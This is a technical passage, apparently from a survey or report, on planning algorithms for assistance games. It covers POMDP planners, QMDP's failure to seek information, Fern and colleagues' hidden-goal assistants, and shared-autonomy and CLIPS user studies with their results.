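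Malik and colleagues also expect their method to apply to newer planners such as SARSOP (Kurniawati and colleagues, 2008) and DESPOT (Ye and colleagues, 2017). SARSOP is related to PBVI and concentrates on beliefs the agent would reach under near-optimal policies, which avoids computation on beliefs that arise only after obviously bad actions. DESPOT searches a tree, as POMCP does, but it fixes a limited number of random scenarios in advance, so the tree contains only the observations that occur in those scenarios.

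Adapting SARSOP or DESPOT could make assistance games faster to solve, but the human's choices and the robot's would still depend on each other. An adapted SARSOP would still have to jointly choose the robot's responses to all the human's actions. An adapted DESPOT could fix the chance events in advance but would still have to work out what the human does in each scenario.

### General planners in 2025 and 2026

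Recent POMDP planners can handle far more actions than those of 2018. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) introduces VOPP, a planner that runs up to 60,000 simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. Earlier parallel planners lost time coordinating their simulations, partly because each simulation had to find the best action from shared estimates that kept changing. VOPP instead draws actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated values, and uses a formula to combine the values of all actions at a belief. It can therefore update an entire level of the search tree at once.

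Hoerger and colleagues tested VOPP on a version of RockSample in which two rovers cooperate and the quality of each rock is hidden. The version with 20 rocks had 625 joint actions. With one second of planning per step, VOPP's average reward was 58.8, compared with 47.9 for a parallel version of DESPOT, 20.9 for DESPOT itself and 6.7 for POMCP. The version with 50 rocks had 3,025 joint actions, and VOPP's average reward was 45.1. The programs for the other three planners crashed on this version, as they had on every map larger than 36 × 36 with 36 rocks, so the crashes show a limit of the available software and not necessarily of the algorithms.

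A cooking game with four ingredients and four recipes gives the coordinator 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 actions, almost the same number. A planner like VOPP might therefore directly solve the coordinator's POMDP for this game, where ordinary POMCP reached only 0.429 in 2018. However, each extra recipe would multiply the number of actions by five, so faster hardware would allow only a few more recipes.

Long games remain difficult too. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Think Fast and Far* that most online planners try every action at each belief they sample and tend to perform poorly when they must look more than 15 steps ahead. Their planner handles robot tasks that require looking up to 3,000 steps ahead. It uses a fast motion planner to propose whole sequences of movements, so the search doesn't have to consider every action at every step.

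That planner solves a modified problem in which the robot is penalized for departing from a reference policy, and the best policy for this problem may not be the best for the original one. Also, a motion planner can suggest promising sequences of movements, but there is no obvious equivalent for a human's signals. AssistanceZero (Laidlaw et al., 2025) instead adds learned neural networks to tree search to handle far larger assistance games.

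Researchers have mostly tested the general planners on problems other than assistance games. *POMDPPlanners* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) presents a software package with several modern planners and nine test environments, including RockSample and PacMan but no assistance game. Liang and colleagues test on navigation and manipulation tasks, and the tests of Hoerger and colleagues include no assistance game either.

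The test closest to an assistance game has a robot cross a hall containing 300 people. Each person is either curious and tends to approach the robot, or shy and tends to back away. The robot has to infer which from how they move. People's reactions follow fixed probabilities and do not depend on what the robot would learn from them, so VOPP can treat the people as part of the environment.

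## Planning against a fixed model of the human

The difficulty for the adapted planners is that the human's choices change whenever the robot's plan does. This difficulty disappears if a designer knows in advance how the human behaves. Let πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) be the probability that a human with reward parameter θ takes action aᴴ in state s. If the robot's plan doesn't affect these probabilities, the human becomes part of the robot's environment, and the assistance game becomes an ordinary POMDP.

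### A POMDP with only the robot's actions

The hidden state is still (s, θ), but the planner chooses only aᴿ, so it has |Aᴿ| actions. The transition function averages over what the human might do:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = 1[θ′ = θ] Σ_{aᴴ} πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

The robot observes s′ and aᴴ. Given the new state s′, the probability that it sees her take action aᴴ is

O(aᴴ | s, θ, aᴿ, s′) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) / Σ_a πᴴ(a | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a, aᴿ).

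Planners mostly need the product of the two, which is simply πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) when θ′ = θ. Malik and colleagues write the dynamics this way, and also let her policy depend on aᴿ for games in which she sees the robot's move first. The reward for aᴿ is R averaged over her actions, and Bayes' rule becomes

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ).

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) formalizes this reduction. Under it, the number of actions no longer grows with the number of reward parameters. The guarantees for point-based value iteration and POMCP also hold, without the doubts that apply to the adapted versions, because the observation probabilities don't change during planning.

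The robot still has a reason to seek information. In the cooking game, a human who adds only what her recipe still needs will reveal the recipe as soon as the counter holds one bread and one meat. A planner will try to reach that state if the information is worth the steps needed to get there.

The human's policy can also depend on more than s and θ. If she copies the robot's last ingredient, the designer can add that ingredient to the state. If her reliability β is unknown, the designer can treat it as a second hidden variable. With ten possible values of θ and five of β, the robot has to infer which of 50 combinations is correct, but its number of actions doesn't change.

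What this approach gives up is the choice of πᴴ. The best joint policy has the value

max_{πᴴ} max_{πᴿ} J(πᴴ, πᴿ),

and planning against a fixed human performs only the inner maximisation. The result is a best response to her policy, which may be far below the joint optimum if her policy is uninformative.

### Asking people what they want

Researchers planned against fixed models of people well before anyone defined assistance games. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, considers a system that must make a decision for a user without knowing the user's utility function u. The hidden state is u, which never changes. At each step the system either asks a question, which carries a penalty, or makes a decision, which ends the process. A fixed response model Pr(r | q, u) gives the probability of each answer r to question q.

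A typical question asks whether the user would prefer a certain outcome to a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability l and the worst otherwise. Suppose the outcome's utility is initially equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and users answer wrongly 10% of the time. If the system asks with l = 0.5 and the user says they prefer the certain outcome, the probability that its utility is above 0.5 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

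Boutilier uses a POMDP because a system that evaluates questions one at a time can fail to ask any. Suppose a safe dish is worth 0.6 to every diner, while a special dish is worth 1 to diners who like both of its main ingredients and 0 to everyone else. A diner likes each ingredient with probability 1/2, independently. After one "yes", the special dish is worth only 1/2 on average, so no single answer changes the decision, and such a system asks nothing. But a system that asks about the second ingredient after a "yes" to the first will serve the special dish a quarter of the time and gain 0.4 each time. If each question reduces the value by 0.02, the average net gain is 0.07.

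Because utilities are continuous, the system can't list the states. Boutilier represents beliefs as mixtures of simple distributions and approximates the value of each question under a mixture as the weighted average of its values under the components. This average is generally an overestimate because the value function is convex, though the paper presents it as an exact identity. If one component assigns probability 1 to the user wanting a sandwich and the other assigns probability 1 to soup, the average is the value the system would get if it were about to learn which one the user wanted.

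COACH, a system that Boger and colleagues described in 2005, prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) note in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that the person's goal is always the same and the only hidden variable is whether their responsiveness is low or high. The model has just 1,280 states, so Boger and colleagues could solve it exactly before anyone used the system.

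### Hidden goals

Fern and colleagues generalise such systems with the hidden-goal MDP. A human, whom they call the agent, has a goal g from a finite set. The assistant sees the world and her actions but not g. The two take turns, and the human follows a fixed policy π(a | s, g), which need not be good. Their earlier paper with the same title called the model an assistant POMDP.

A hidden-goal MDP is effectively a collection of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved that finding the best finite-horizon policy is PSPACE-complete even if the environment is deterministic, although the model looks much simpler than a general POMDP. The same problem is only NP-complete for deterministic POMDPs. The hidden-goal problem is harder because the human's policy can still be random.

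The proof resembles the one that used a game with switches to show that assistance games are PSPACE-complete, except that the human now provides the coin tosses by setting some of the switches at random, regardless of her goal. So fixing the human's policy doesn't move the problem into an easier complexity class in the worst case, although it does remove the coordinator's exponentially long list of actions.

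Fern and colleagues call the hard cases "quite pathological" because the human's actions in them reveal almost nothing about her goal until the end. Someone walking to the kitchen or opening folders usually gives much better clues about their goal.

### A bound on the number of wrong suggestions

To exclude these cases, Fern and colleagues define the helper-action MDP. Each human action has a matching helper action, such as opening a door the human is about to use. The human has a set of acceptable actions for each state and goal. If the assistant's help matches an acceptable action, she takes that action and they receive a reward of 1. Otherwise, she ignores the help and takes an acceptable action instead, without penalty.

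An assistant that knew the human's goal would always help correctly, so the regret of a real assistant is the number of times the human rejects its help. Fern and colleagues propose a simple rule to keep this number low. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the human has done and offers the action that is acceptable for the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability.

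Every rejection at least halves the total prior probability of the remaining goals. Suppose this total is M, and the offered action is acceptable for goals with total probability m. If the human rejects it, those goals are ruled out, leaving at most M − m. She then takes another action, which is acceptable for goals with total probability at most m, because the assistant offers the action with the highest such probability. The surviving goals therefore have total probability at most the smaller of m and M − m, which is at most M/2.

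After n rejections, the surviving goals have probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal is always among them, so if its prior probability is P(g), the assistant makes at most log₂(1/P(g)) mistakes. The expected number is at most the entropy of the prior,

Σ_g P(g) log₂(1/P(g)).

The entropy of the goal distribution is 3 bits for eight equally likely goals and 1.75 bits for four goals with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An assistant that doesn't know the prior can treat all goals as equally likely and will never make more than log₂|G| mistakes, where |G| is the number of goals. No method can improve on this bound by more than a factor of two in general, because in some environments each of the human's log₂|G| steps is a choice between two equally likely directions, and every assistant is wrong half the time.

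The bound depends on the human never taking an unacceptable action. If she takes one by mistake, the assistant may delete her true goal from the list, just as one wrong action can mislead a robot that expects a perfectly rational partner.

A simple rule with few mistakes is not necessarily optimal, and finding the optimal policy can still be hard:

| Problem | What the assistant optimises | Complexity |
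|---|---|---|
| Hidden-goal MDP without chance in the environment | expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action MDP | expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action MDP without chance in the environment, with a small fixed number of acceptable actions | worst-case regret | NP-complete |
| Helper-action MDP without chance in the environment, with one acceptable action | worst-case regret | P |

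When only one action is acceptable for each state and goal, the simple rule also earns the highest possible expected reward. In the last row of the table, the smallest worst-case number of mistakes depends on the shape of the tree formed by the routes to the goals. With eight routes, an assistant may make three mistakes if the routes split in half three times, but at most one if they leave a main road one at a time, because it can always suggest staying on the road.

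### Assistants tested on people

Everyday tasks don't always fit the helper-action model, and an assistant rarely knows a new user's policy. Fern and colleagues start with the Boltzmann-rational policy of someone working without an assistant and treat it as a set number of past observations. Suppose this initial policy predicts that a person will go left 80% of the time at a junction, and it counts as ten observations. If the person then goes right on eight of the next ten visits, the estimate for left falls to (8 + 2)/20, or 50%.

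The assistants update the probabilities of the goals after each action, but they use shortcuts instead of solving the full POMDP. One shortcut, called rollout, evaluates an action by simulating how the user would finish the task alone after it. With another, the assistant acts as if the goal were about to become known.

Twelve computer science students took part in tests of two tasks. In one, users crossed a grid to fetch an object, and the assistant tried to open the right door at each square. Compared with the shortest unaided route, rollout with an updated model of each user saved 55% of the user's actions, and a method that kept the default model saved 51%. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Some users took the same path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible.

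In the other task, users cooked one of eight dishes, and the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients. The assistant saved 64% of the user's actions with rollout and 54% without it. Without rollout, it tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the rest.

Fern and colleagues also tested whether looking further ahead would help, using simulated users who followed policies learned from the students. In the door task, the deepest search raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen task, it changed the saving by less than one percentage point. These users revealed their goals by pursuing them, so the assistant gained little from planning to learn more.

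A third test used records of 810 requests to open or save files in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions after each step. Simulated users reached the right folder in 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 for an existing predictor that made suggestions only once and 2.6 for the Windows default.

### Larger planners and learned models

*POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2012) used planning over beliefs to control a sidekick, a computer-controlled character that helps a human player, in a cooperative pursuit game. It compared this approach with simpler planners that treat the state as known and therefore cannot value an action for what it reveals about the human's intentions.

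*AssistanceZero* applies the idea to a much larger problem, helping people build structures in Minecraft. Its neural network learns to predict both the human's actions and the rewards, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. The paper contrasts this approach with autocomplete tools, which predict what the user will do next and offer to do it. An assistant that predicts the user is about to build the left wall can start on the right one instead. Fern and colleagues also distinguish assistance from imitation, comparing the assistant to a secretary who learns an employer's habits to help her, not to replace her.

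Inverse reinforcement learning fits the same pattern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that many of its algorithms in effect estimate θ in order to best respond to a fixed human policy, that of either a perfect expert or a Boltzmann-rational one. The algorithms differ mainly in which human policy they assume.

### What is lost when the human doesn't teach

Malik and colleagues used cooking games with three ingredients to measure how much worse a human and robot do when the human acts as if she were alone. The robot had the correct model of her and solved the resulting POMDP. The pair still failed to make the right dish up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes, while the optimal joint policy always succeeded. No robot could have done better with her policy, so the whole difference comes from her behaviour.

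With two recipes, the robot begins by adding meat in both solutions. If the human acts alone, picking at random among the ingredients she needs, the robot is often still unsure of the recipe when it makes its last move. In the joint solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. If she waits, both players add bread. If she adds tomatoes, one player adds bread and the other adds more tomatoes.

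Waiting would waste a move for someone cooking alone, but here it is a clear signal to the robot. Adding bread to signal a sandwich would work equally well if the robot expected it and the human never added bread first when making soup. But if the robot expected bread and the human waited, the robot would have no valid belief unless its model included a small probability of random actions.

### Does the human's behaviour or the robot's model matter more?

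The mismatched pairs described earlier come from a larger experiment, in which Malik and colleagues paired each of four simulated humans with each of four robots in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. Two of the humans followed the teaching policy from the joint solution, and two acted as if alone. In each case, one human was rational and the other was noisy (Boltzmann-rational). Each robot planned for one of these four humans. The table gives the percentage of games in which each human-robot pair made the right dish.

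| Actual human | Robot expects rational teaching | Robot expects noisy teaching | Robot expects rational, alone | Robot expects noisy, alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, rational | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 94 |
| Teaches, noisy | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 | 91 |
| Acts alone, rational | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 | 70 |
| Acts alone, noisy | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 | 41 |
| Average | 77 | 77 | 76 | 66 | |

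The human's behaviour affects the success rate much more than the robot's model of it does. Averaged over the other factors, the success rate is 37 percentage points higher when the human teaches than when she acts alone, but only five points higher when the robot expects teaching than when it expects her to act alone. Teaching also makes the pair less sensitive to mistakes. On average, noise lowers the success rate by three points when the human teaches and by 29 when she acts alone.

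Three of the four robots have nearly identical averages. Most of the five-point difference comes from the fourth, which expects a noisy human acting alone. It succeeds with teaching humans only 75% of the time, probably because it treats clear signals as weak evidence.

Small differences in the table are not reliable. In theory, the robot with the right model of the human does at least as well as any other robot paired with the same human. But with a rational human acting alone, the robot that expects rational teaching did slightly better than the one with the right model, probably because of chance or an imperfect solution.

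A designer can choose the robot but usually not the human, so it is more practical to compare robots within each row. The robot that expects noisy teaching scores at most about eight points below the best robot for a given human. The worst shortfall is 11 points for the robot that expects a rational human acting alone, 13 for the one that expects rational teaching and 25 for the one that expects a noisy human acting alone. In this game, a designer who doesn't know how people will behave should therefore plan for noisy teaching.

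In a follow-up, Malik and colleagues tested more kinds of human error, including occasionally acting at random and waiting too often. Teaching still led to higher success rates and made the pair less sensitive to errors. But the humans were all simulated, and they either followed the joint solution's teaching policy or did not teach at all. Real people may teach in ways the robot doesn't expect.

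### When a fixed model is the better choice

The joint solution is useful only if people behave roughly as it prescribes. It requires a human who knows θ, can predict the robot's plan, and chooses the same code as the robot when several are equally good. If a designer has good data on how people behave, a best response to that behaviour will help those people at least as much as the robot's half of the joint solution.

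*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human knows θ. She repeatedly chooses among several options and learns how good they are from her rewards, while the robot sees her choices but not the rewards. Her behaviour depends on what she has learned so far, so the hidden state must include what she has learned as well as the options' true values. In *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, one of the researchers recalls finding it "very weird" to assume that people know their reward function and act optimally.

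Chan and colleagues also find that a human who does better alone does not necessarily do better with the robot's help. A human whose policy earns less alone may give the robot more information about the rewards she has seen. This agrees with the cooking results, although here she passes on what she has just learned instead of what she knew from the start.

A fixed model is less reliable when people adapt to the robot. Fern and colleagues assume the human is unaware of the assistant and its beliefs, but someone who notices that the robot responds to hints may start giving them. In the pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 10 of 12 participants preferred the robot that expected to be taught, and 9 found it easier to work with. Data from people working alone would not show how they behave with such a robot.

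Planning for a human who acts alone can even discourage her from teaching. In the three-value paperclip game, a robot that expects her to act alone has no reason to prepare a helpful response if she makes one paperclip and one staple, so the players can get stuck with the suboptimal pair of policies described earlier.

A little noise in the model solves the problem in this game. A human modelled as Boltzmann-rational makes one of each by mistake equally often when θ is 0.2 and when it is 0.8, so the robot's mean estimate of θ after seeing one of each is between 0.48 and 0.5, and its best response is to make 50 of each. As long as the noise is too small to change the robot's other responses, a human with θ = 0.48 can earn 51 instead of 47.84 by signalling. If she notices this and starts to signal, the two reach the optimal joint policy, even though the robot planned for a human who would never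 teach it.

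## Planners that assume the uncertainty will vanish

Once the human's behaviour is fixed, the robot faces an ordinary POMDP, but finding its best finite-horizon policy is still PSPACE-complete. One shortcut that Fern and colleagues used in their assistants was to act as if the goal were about to become known. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced this shortcut, called QMDP. Planning this way takes very little computation, but the robot never takes an action in order to learn.

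### One ordinary problem for each goal

A robot that knew θ would face an MDP. For each θ, the planner solves that MDP and records how much each robot action would earn:

Q_θ(s, aᴿ) = Σ_{aᴴ} πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) [ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V_θ(s′) ],

where V_θ(s′) is the highest value of Q_θ at s′. During play, the robot takes the action with the highest average under its current belief:

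max_{aᴿ} Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(s, aᴿ).

With 1,000 world states and ten values of θ, the planner solves ten 1,000-state MDPs once, before the game starts. After that, the robot only has to update its belief and compare one weighted average per action. It still learns from the human by Bayes' rule, as an optimal robot would. The approximation affects only how it plans ahead. V_θ(s′) is the value of continuing from s′ with θ known, so the robot chooses its current action under uncertainty but assumes it will know θ from the next step on.

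This forecast is never too low. A robot that doesn't know θ has to use one policy π for every θ, while the forecast uses the best policy for each:

max_π Σ_θ b(θ) V^π_θ(s) ≤ Σ_θ b(θ) max_π V^π_θ(s).

QMDP's score lies between the two sides because it requires the same action for every θ now but allows a different policy for each θ from the next step on.

An overestimate can still lead to the right action. In the two-step cooking game with a human who picks at random among the ingredients she needs, QMDP scores bread at 3/4 when the odds are even, although no robot can earn more than 7/12. Bread has the highest score, and it is the best first move. The last step has no future reward to overestimate, so the QMDP robot plays this game optimally.

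### Waiting for an answer that never comes

The shortcut fails badly when the robot has to act to get the information. Suppose a robot has a parcel for one of two people, A and B, who are equally likely to be the intended recipient. Delivering the parcel ends the game, with a reward of 10 if the choice is right and −10 if it is wrong. Asking gives a reward of −1 and reveals the answer. Waiting gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. The discount factor is 0.95.

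A robot that knew the answer would deliver at once and earn 10, so QMDP assigns a discounted future value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 whether the robot asks or waits.

| Action | QMDP's score | True value, if the robot acts optimally afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| deliver to A or to B | 0 | 0 |
| ask | −1 + 9.5 = 8.5 | 8.5 |
| wait | 9.5 | 0.95 × 8.5 = 8.075 |

QMDP scores asking correctly but overrates waiting, because it assumes that the robot will have full information at the next step whichever action it takes. Asking is the only action that provides that information, but under this assumption it has no advantage, so the robot waits. Waiting does not change its belief, so it repeats the same calculation at every step and never stops waiting. It earns 0, while a robot that asked first would earn 8.5.

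A small penalty for waiting makes this worse. If each wait has a penalty of 0.5, QMDP scores waiting at 9 and still ranks it above asking. The penalties then add up to a discounted total of −10, which is worse than delivering the parcel to someone at random. If the penalty for waiting is more than 1, the robot asks, but only because asking then has the smaller penalty.

The QMDP robot is also too slow to act on good evidence. If it is 95% sure that the parcel is for A, delivering is worth 9, which is more than asking is worth. The robot still waits, because it delivers only when it is more than 97.5% sure, while the correct threshold is 92.5%.

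*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) describes a physician with similar options, who can wait and see, order tests or start a treatment such as surgery. Waiting is usually risky because the disease may progress, but a physician who planned with QMDP would still order a test only if it was worth doing as a treatment.

### How quickly the human reveals the goal

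In many assistance problems the robot doesn't need to ask, because the human is pursuing the goal herself and her actions give it away. Suppose that in each step the person who wants the parcel comes to the door with probability q, whatever the robot does. A robot that waits for this earns

W = 9.5q / (0.05 + 0.95q).

| Chance per step that the human reveals the goal | Waiting earns | The best policy earns | Loss from using QMDP |
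|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.05 | 4.87 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| 0.1 | 6.55 | 8.5 | 1.95 |
| 0.3 | 8.51 | 8.51 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9.05 | 9.05 | 0 |

When q is above about 0.3, waiting is the best policy, and the QMDP robot waits. This threshold depends on the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty were only 0.1, waiting would be best only when q was above about 0.82, although mistakenly waiting at q = 0.5 would lose the robot just 0.35.

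Neglecting information therefore does little harm when the human soon reveals her goal without prompting, or while the same action suits every likely goal. For example, if she wants either a sandwich or soup and both recipes use bread, a cooking robot can add the bread first. She may have shown which dish she wants by the time the recipes call for different ingredients.

Ignoring the value of gathering information leads to poor plans when only the robot's own actions can produce that information, or when the human is waiting for the robot to move first. Even a human who is acting may reveal nothing if her best action is the same for several goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse this problem in a block-building task. They also extend QMDP to two players, for games in which one human action can reveal the goal.

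### Sharing control of a robot arm

In shared autonomy, a robot arm adds its own movements to those of the user steering it, and the steering gives the robot a steady stream of clues about the user's goal. Many earlier systems first predicted the goal and helped only when they were confident of it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead treats the goal as the hidden state of a POMDP and uses QMDP, also known as hindsight optimization, to help with all the likely goals at once. If two objects are both ahead of the robot's hand, moving forward helps with either, so the robot moves forward even when both are equally likely to be the goal. If the hand is between them, no movement helps with both, and the robot needs the user to steer toward one.

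The robot assumes that the user ignores its help and that, for a given goal, the probability of a sequence of joystick inputs falls exponentially with the sequence's cost. It infers the goal only from these inputs. If it also used the arm's movement, it would treat its own motion towards a likely goal as evidence that the user wanted that goal, and become more confident in its guess.

The robot calculates the value of each goal as if the user would immediately reveal the goal, let go of the joystick and leave the robot to finish the job. This is unrealistic, but the calculation is simple enough to repeat 50 times a second, which makes the arm feel responsive.

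Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell argue that seeking information would be a poor fit here anyway. A planner that did so might move the arm to where the user's inputs would differ most between goals, and people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

Ten people with experience in robotics tested the method by using two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped every object once with QMDP and once with a system that blended in more help as the robot's hand got close to an object. They were significantly faster with QMDP and moved the joysticks less. Yet they leaned towards the blending system, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer QMDP). With so few people, the difference from the neutral rating of 4 was not statistically significant. One user who was faster with QMDP still disliked "feeling it has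 a mind of its own".

The users' behaviour also contradicted the assumption that they ignore the robot. Some of those who preferred QMDP let the robot do most of the task and only corrected its course. Others, who preferred blending, often opposed its movements.

### Eating and wrapping gifts

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) adds a harder task. Twenty-three able-bodied people used a commercial assistive arm to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so they had to keep switching modes. Each person tried each of four methods five times: steering without help, blending, QMDP, and full autonomy, in which the robot picked the bite.

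People speared their bite more often with QMDP than with blending or without help, and they were faster, averaging 18.5 seconds. The blending system gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average. It could not identify the user's intended bite until the fork was pointing down, and turning the fork was the hardest part of the task. The QMDP robot could turn the fork immediately because every bite required that turn. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never switched modes when using QMDP.

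This time, people liked QMDP significantly better than blending and ranked it higher, even though they felt less in control. Full autonomy was fastest, but some users complained that it ignored what they wanted to eat. On average, people ranked steering without help above both blending and full autonomy, though not significantly.

Many users gave the QMDP robot little input until it had brought the fork close to all three bites, and then steered towards the one they wanted. This information came late, but in time for the robot to use it. The robot coped less well with uncertainty about where the bites were. If its camera had misjudged a bite's position, it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. Its belief covered only which bite the user wanted, so it couldn't interpret the correction.

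In the third study, 28 people wrapped gifts with a two-armed robot. The person tied a ribbon around each of four boxes and the robot stamped each one, but the two could not easily work on the same box at once. The study compared a robot using QMDP with one that chose a box once it was at least 50% sure which box the person would do next, and with one that followed a fixed random order.

The QMDP robot never came within 8 cm of the person's hand, the distance that counted as a collision. Among the 26 people in the analysis, 8 experienced a collision with the robot that predicted and then committed, and 12 with the fixed order. People were idle for 0.46 seconds with QMDP and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order. But the job took 65.9 seconds with QMDP, 60.6 with prediction and 58.6 with the fixed order, because the QMDP robot kept replanning and moved more slowly. Collisions lowered people's ratings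 of the robot, but the method had no significant effect of its own.

In the model for this task, nothing the robot does can reveal the person's goal, so the robot isn't passing up any chance to gather information. It may still expect to learn the goal sooner than it will and put off a decision for too long.

These studies are good evidence that a robot should help before it is sure of the goal. They are much weaker evidence that ignoring the value of information is harmless, because none of them included a planner that takes that value into account.

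### Instructions as evidence

People also reveal their goals by talking. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that combines what a person says with what she does. It models her as planning for both players, carrying out her own part and sometimes mentioning a few steps of the plan aloud. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan, and a language model estimates how likely her words would be if she had that plan in mind. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal.

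CLIPS updates its belief using only the human's words and actions. If it also counted its own actions as part of the joint plan, it could treat its own inaction so far as a sign that the human didn't need help.

CLIPS then uses QMDP to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. In one puzzle, where players open coloured doors to reach gems, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. One leads to both of the gems she might want and the other to only one of them, so CLIPS unlocks the first. In another puzzle, she asks for a red key but needs two to reach her gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

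Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 such puzzles and 25 household tasks. The table compares CLIPS with versions that used only one kind of evidence.

| | Probability given to the true goal, puzzles | Relative time to reach the goal, puzzles | Probability given to the true goal, household tasks | Relative time to reach the goal, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
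| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

In a separate study, 100 people judged the same puzzles. They gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their choices of how to help closely matched CLIPS's.

The tests provide little evidence about what QMDP loses. CLIPS formed its belief after hearing the instruction, then kept that belief fixed while helping a simulated human. None of the other assistants could ask questions. The differences in the table therefore come from better inference about the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that assistants are often uncertain enough that they need to ask a question, and they propose planning over beliefs as a remedy.

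*Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (Eddy, Yel et al., 2026) directly compares QMDP with SARSOP, a point-based planner that accounts for the value of information. It models a project manager who announces a completion date every week without knowing the true one. The manager is penalized for announcing a wrong date, and changing the date can delay the project further. Over 1,000 simulated projects at each of four sizes, QMDP's average reward was about the same as SARSOP's, and in the larger projects QMDP changed the date less often. QMDP should do well on this kind of problem because a new estimate arrives every week whatever the manager announces, and the estimates get more accurate as the project nears its end.

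### Making the robot value information

The complete remedy is to plan over beliefs. In the parcel problem, a planner that tracks its belief accounts for the fact that waiting leaves it at even odds, so it assigns waiting a value of 8.075 and asks instead. However, the number of α-vectors grows rapidly. Pruning doesn't remove this difficulty because, as Hauskrecht points out, finding which vectors are useful is itself intractable. Sampling-based planners such as POMCP avoid part of this work.

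A cheaper remedy is to keep QMDP and add a bonus for information:

score(aᴿ) = Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(s, aᴿ) + λ × (expected fall in the entropy of b).

Here λ is the penalty for each bit of entropy. At even odds, asking about the parcel removes one bit and waiting removes none, so if λ is above 1, the robot asks.

The right λ depends on the belief. At 90% certainty the robot should still ask, but a question removes only 0.47 bits of entropy, so λ has to be above 2.13. At 95% it should deliver, but no λ makes it do so. It waits if λ is below about 3.5 and asks if λ is higher, because the bonus doesn't correct the inflated score for waiting. Entropy also counts every distinction between goals, including those that don't affect what the robot should do. A robot might waste a question finding out which of two dishes someone wants when it would supply the same ingredients for both.

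Such a bonus is attractive because it lets the robot gather information through its ordinary movements, without words. Javdani and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sadigh and colleagues, who planned an autonomous car's motions using predictions of how other drivers would respond, and used those responses to infer the drivers' internal states.

A third option is to give the robot questions it can ask and have it look a few steps ahead. The planner tracks the belief correctly for those steps and uses QMDP's scores only for what comes after. Surprisingly, one or two steps are not enough in the parcel problem:

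| Steps of lookahead | Score for waiting | Score for asking | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain QMDP) | 9.50 | 8.5 | wait |
| 1 | 9.03 | 8.5 | wait |
| 2 | 8.57 | 8.5 | wait |
| 3 | 8.15 | 8.5 | ask |

However far ahead the robot plans, it expects to learn the answer just after the last step without having to ask. Planning further ahead delays that expected moment until discounting makes waiting for it worse than asking a question. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would have to plan 11 steps ahead. If it had four actions and the human could respond to each in four ways, there would be about 18 trillion possible sequences of actions and responses.

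A pessimistic estimate at the end of the search works better here. If the planner assumes that the robot will learn nothing more after the last step and must deliver the parcel, one step of lookahead is enough to make the robot ask. But in the earlier example of the special dish, no single answer changes the decision, so a robot that looked only one question ahead with this estimate would never start asking.

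Search also takes time. In Fern and colleagues' door task, the deepest search took seconds per decision, far too slow for a robot arm that chooses a new movement 50 times a second. A designer could run the search only to decide whether to ask a question, and use QMDP to choose the movements.

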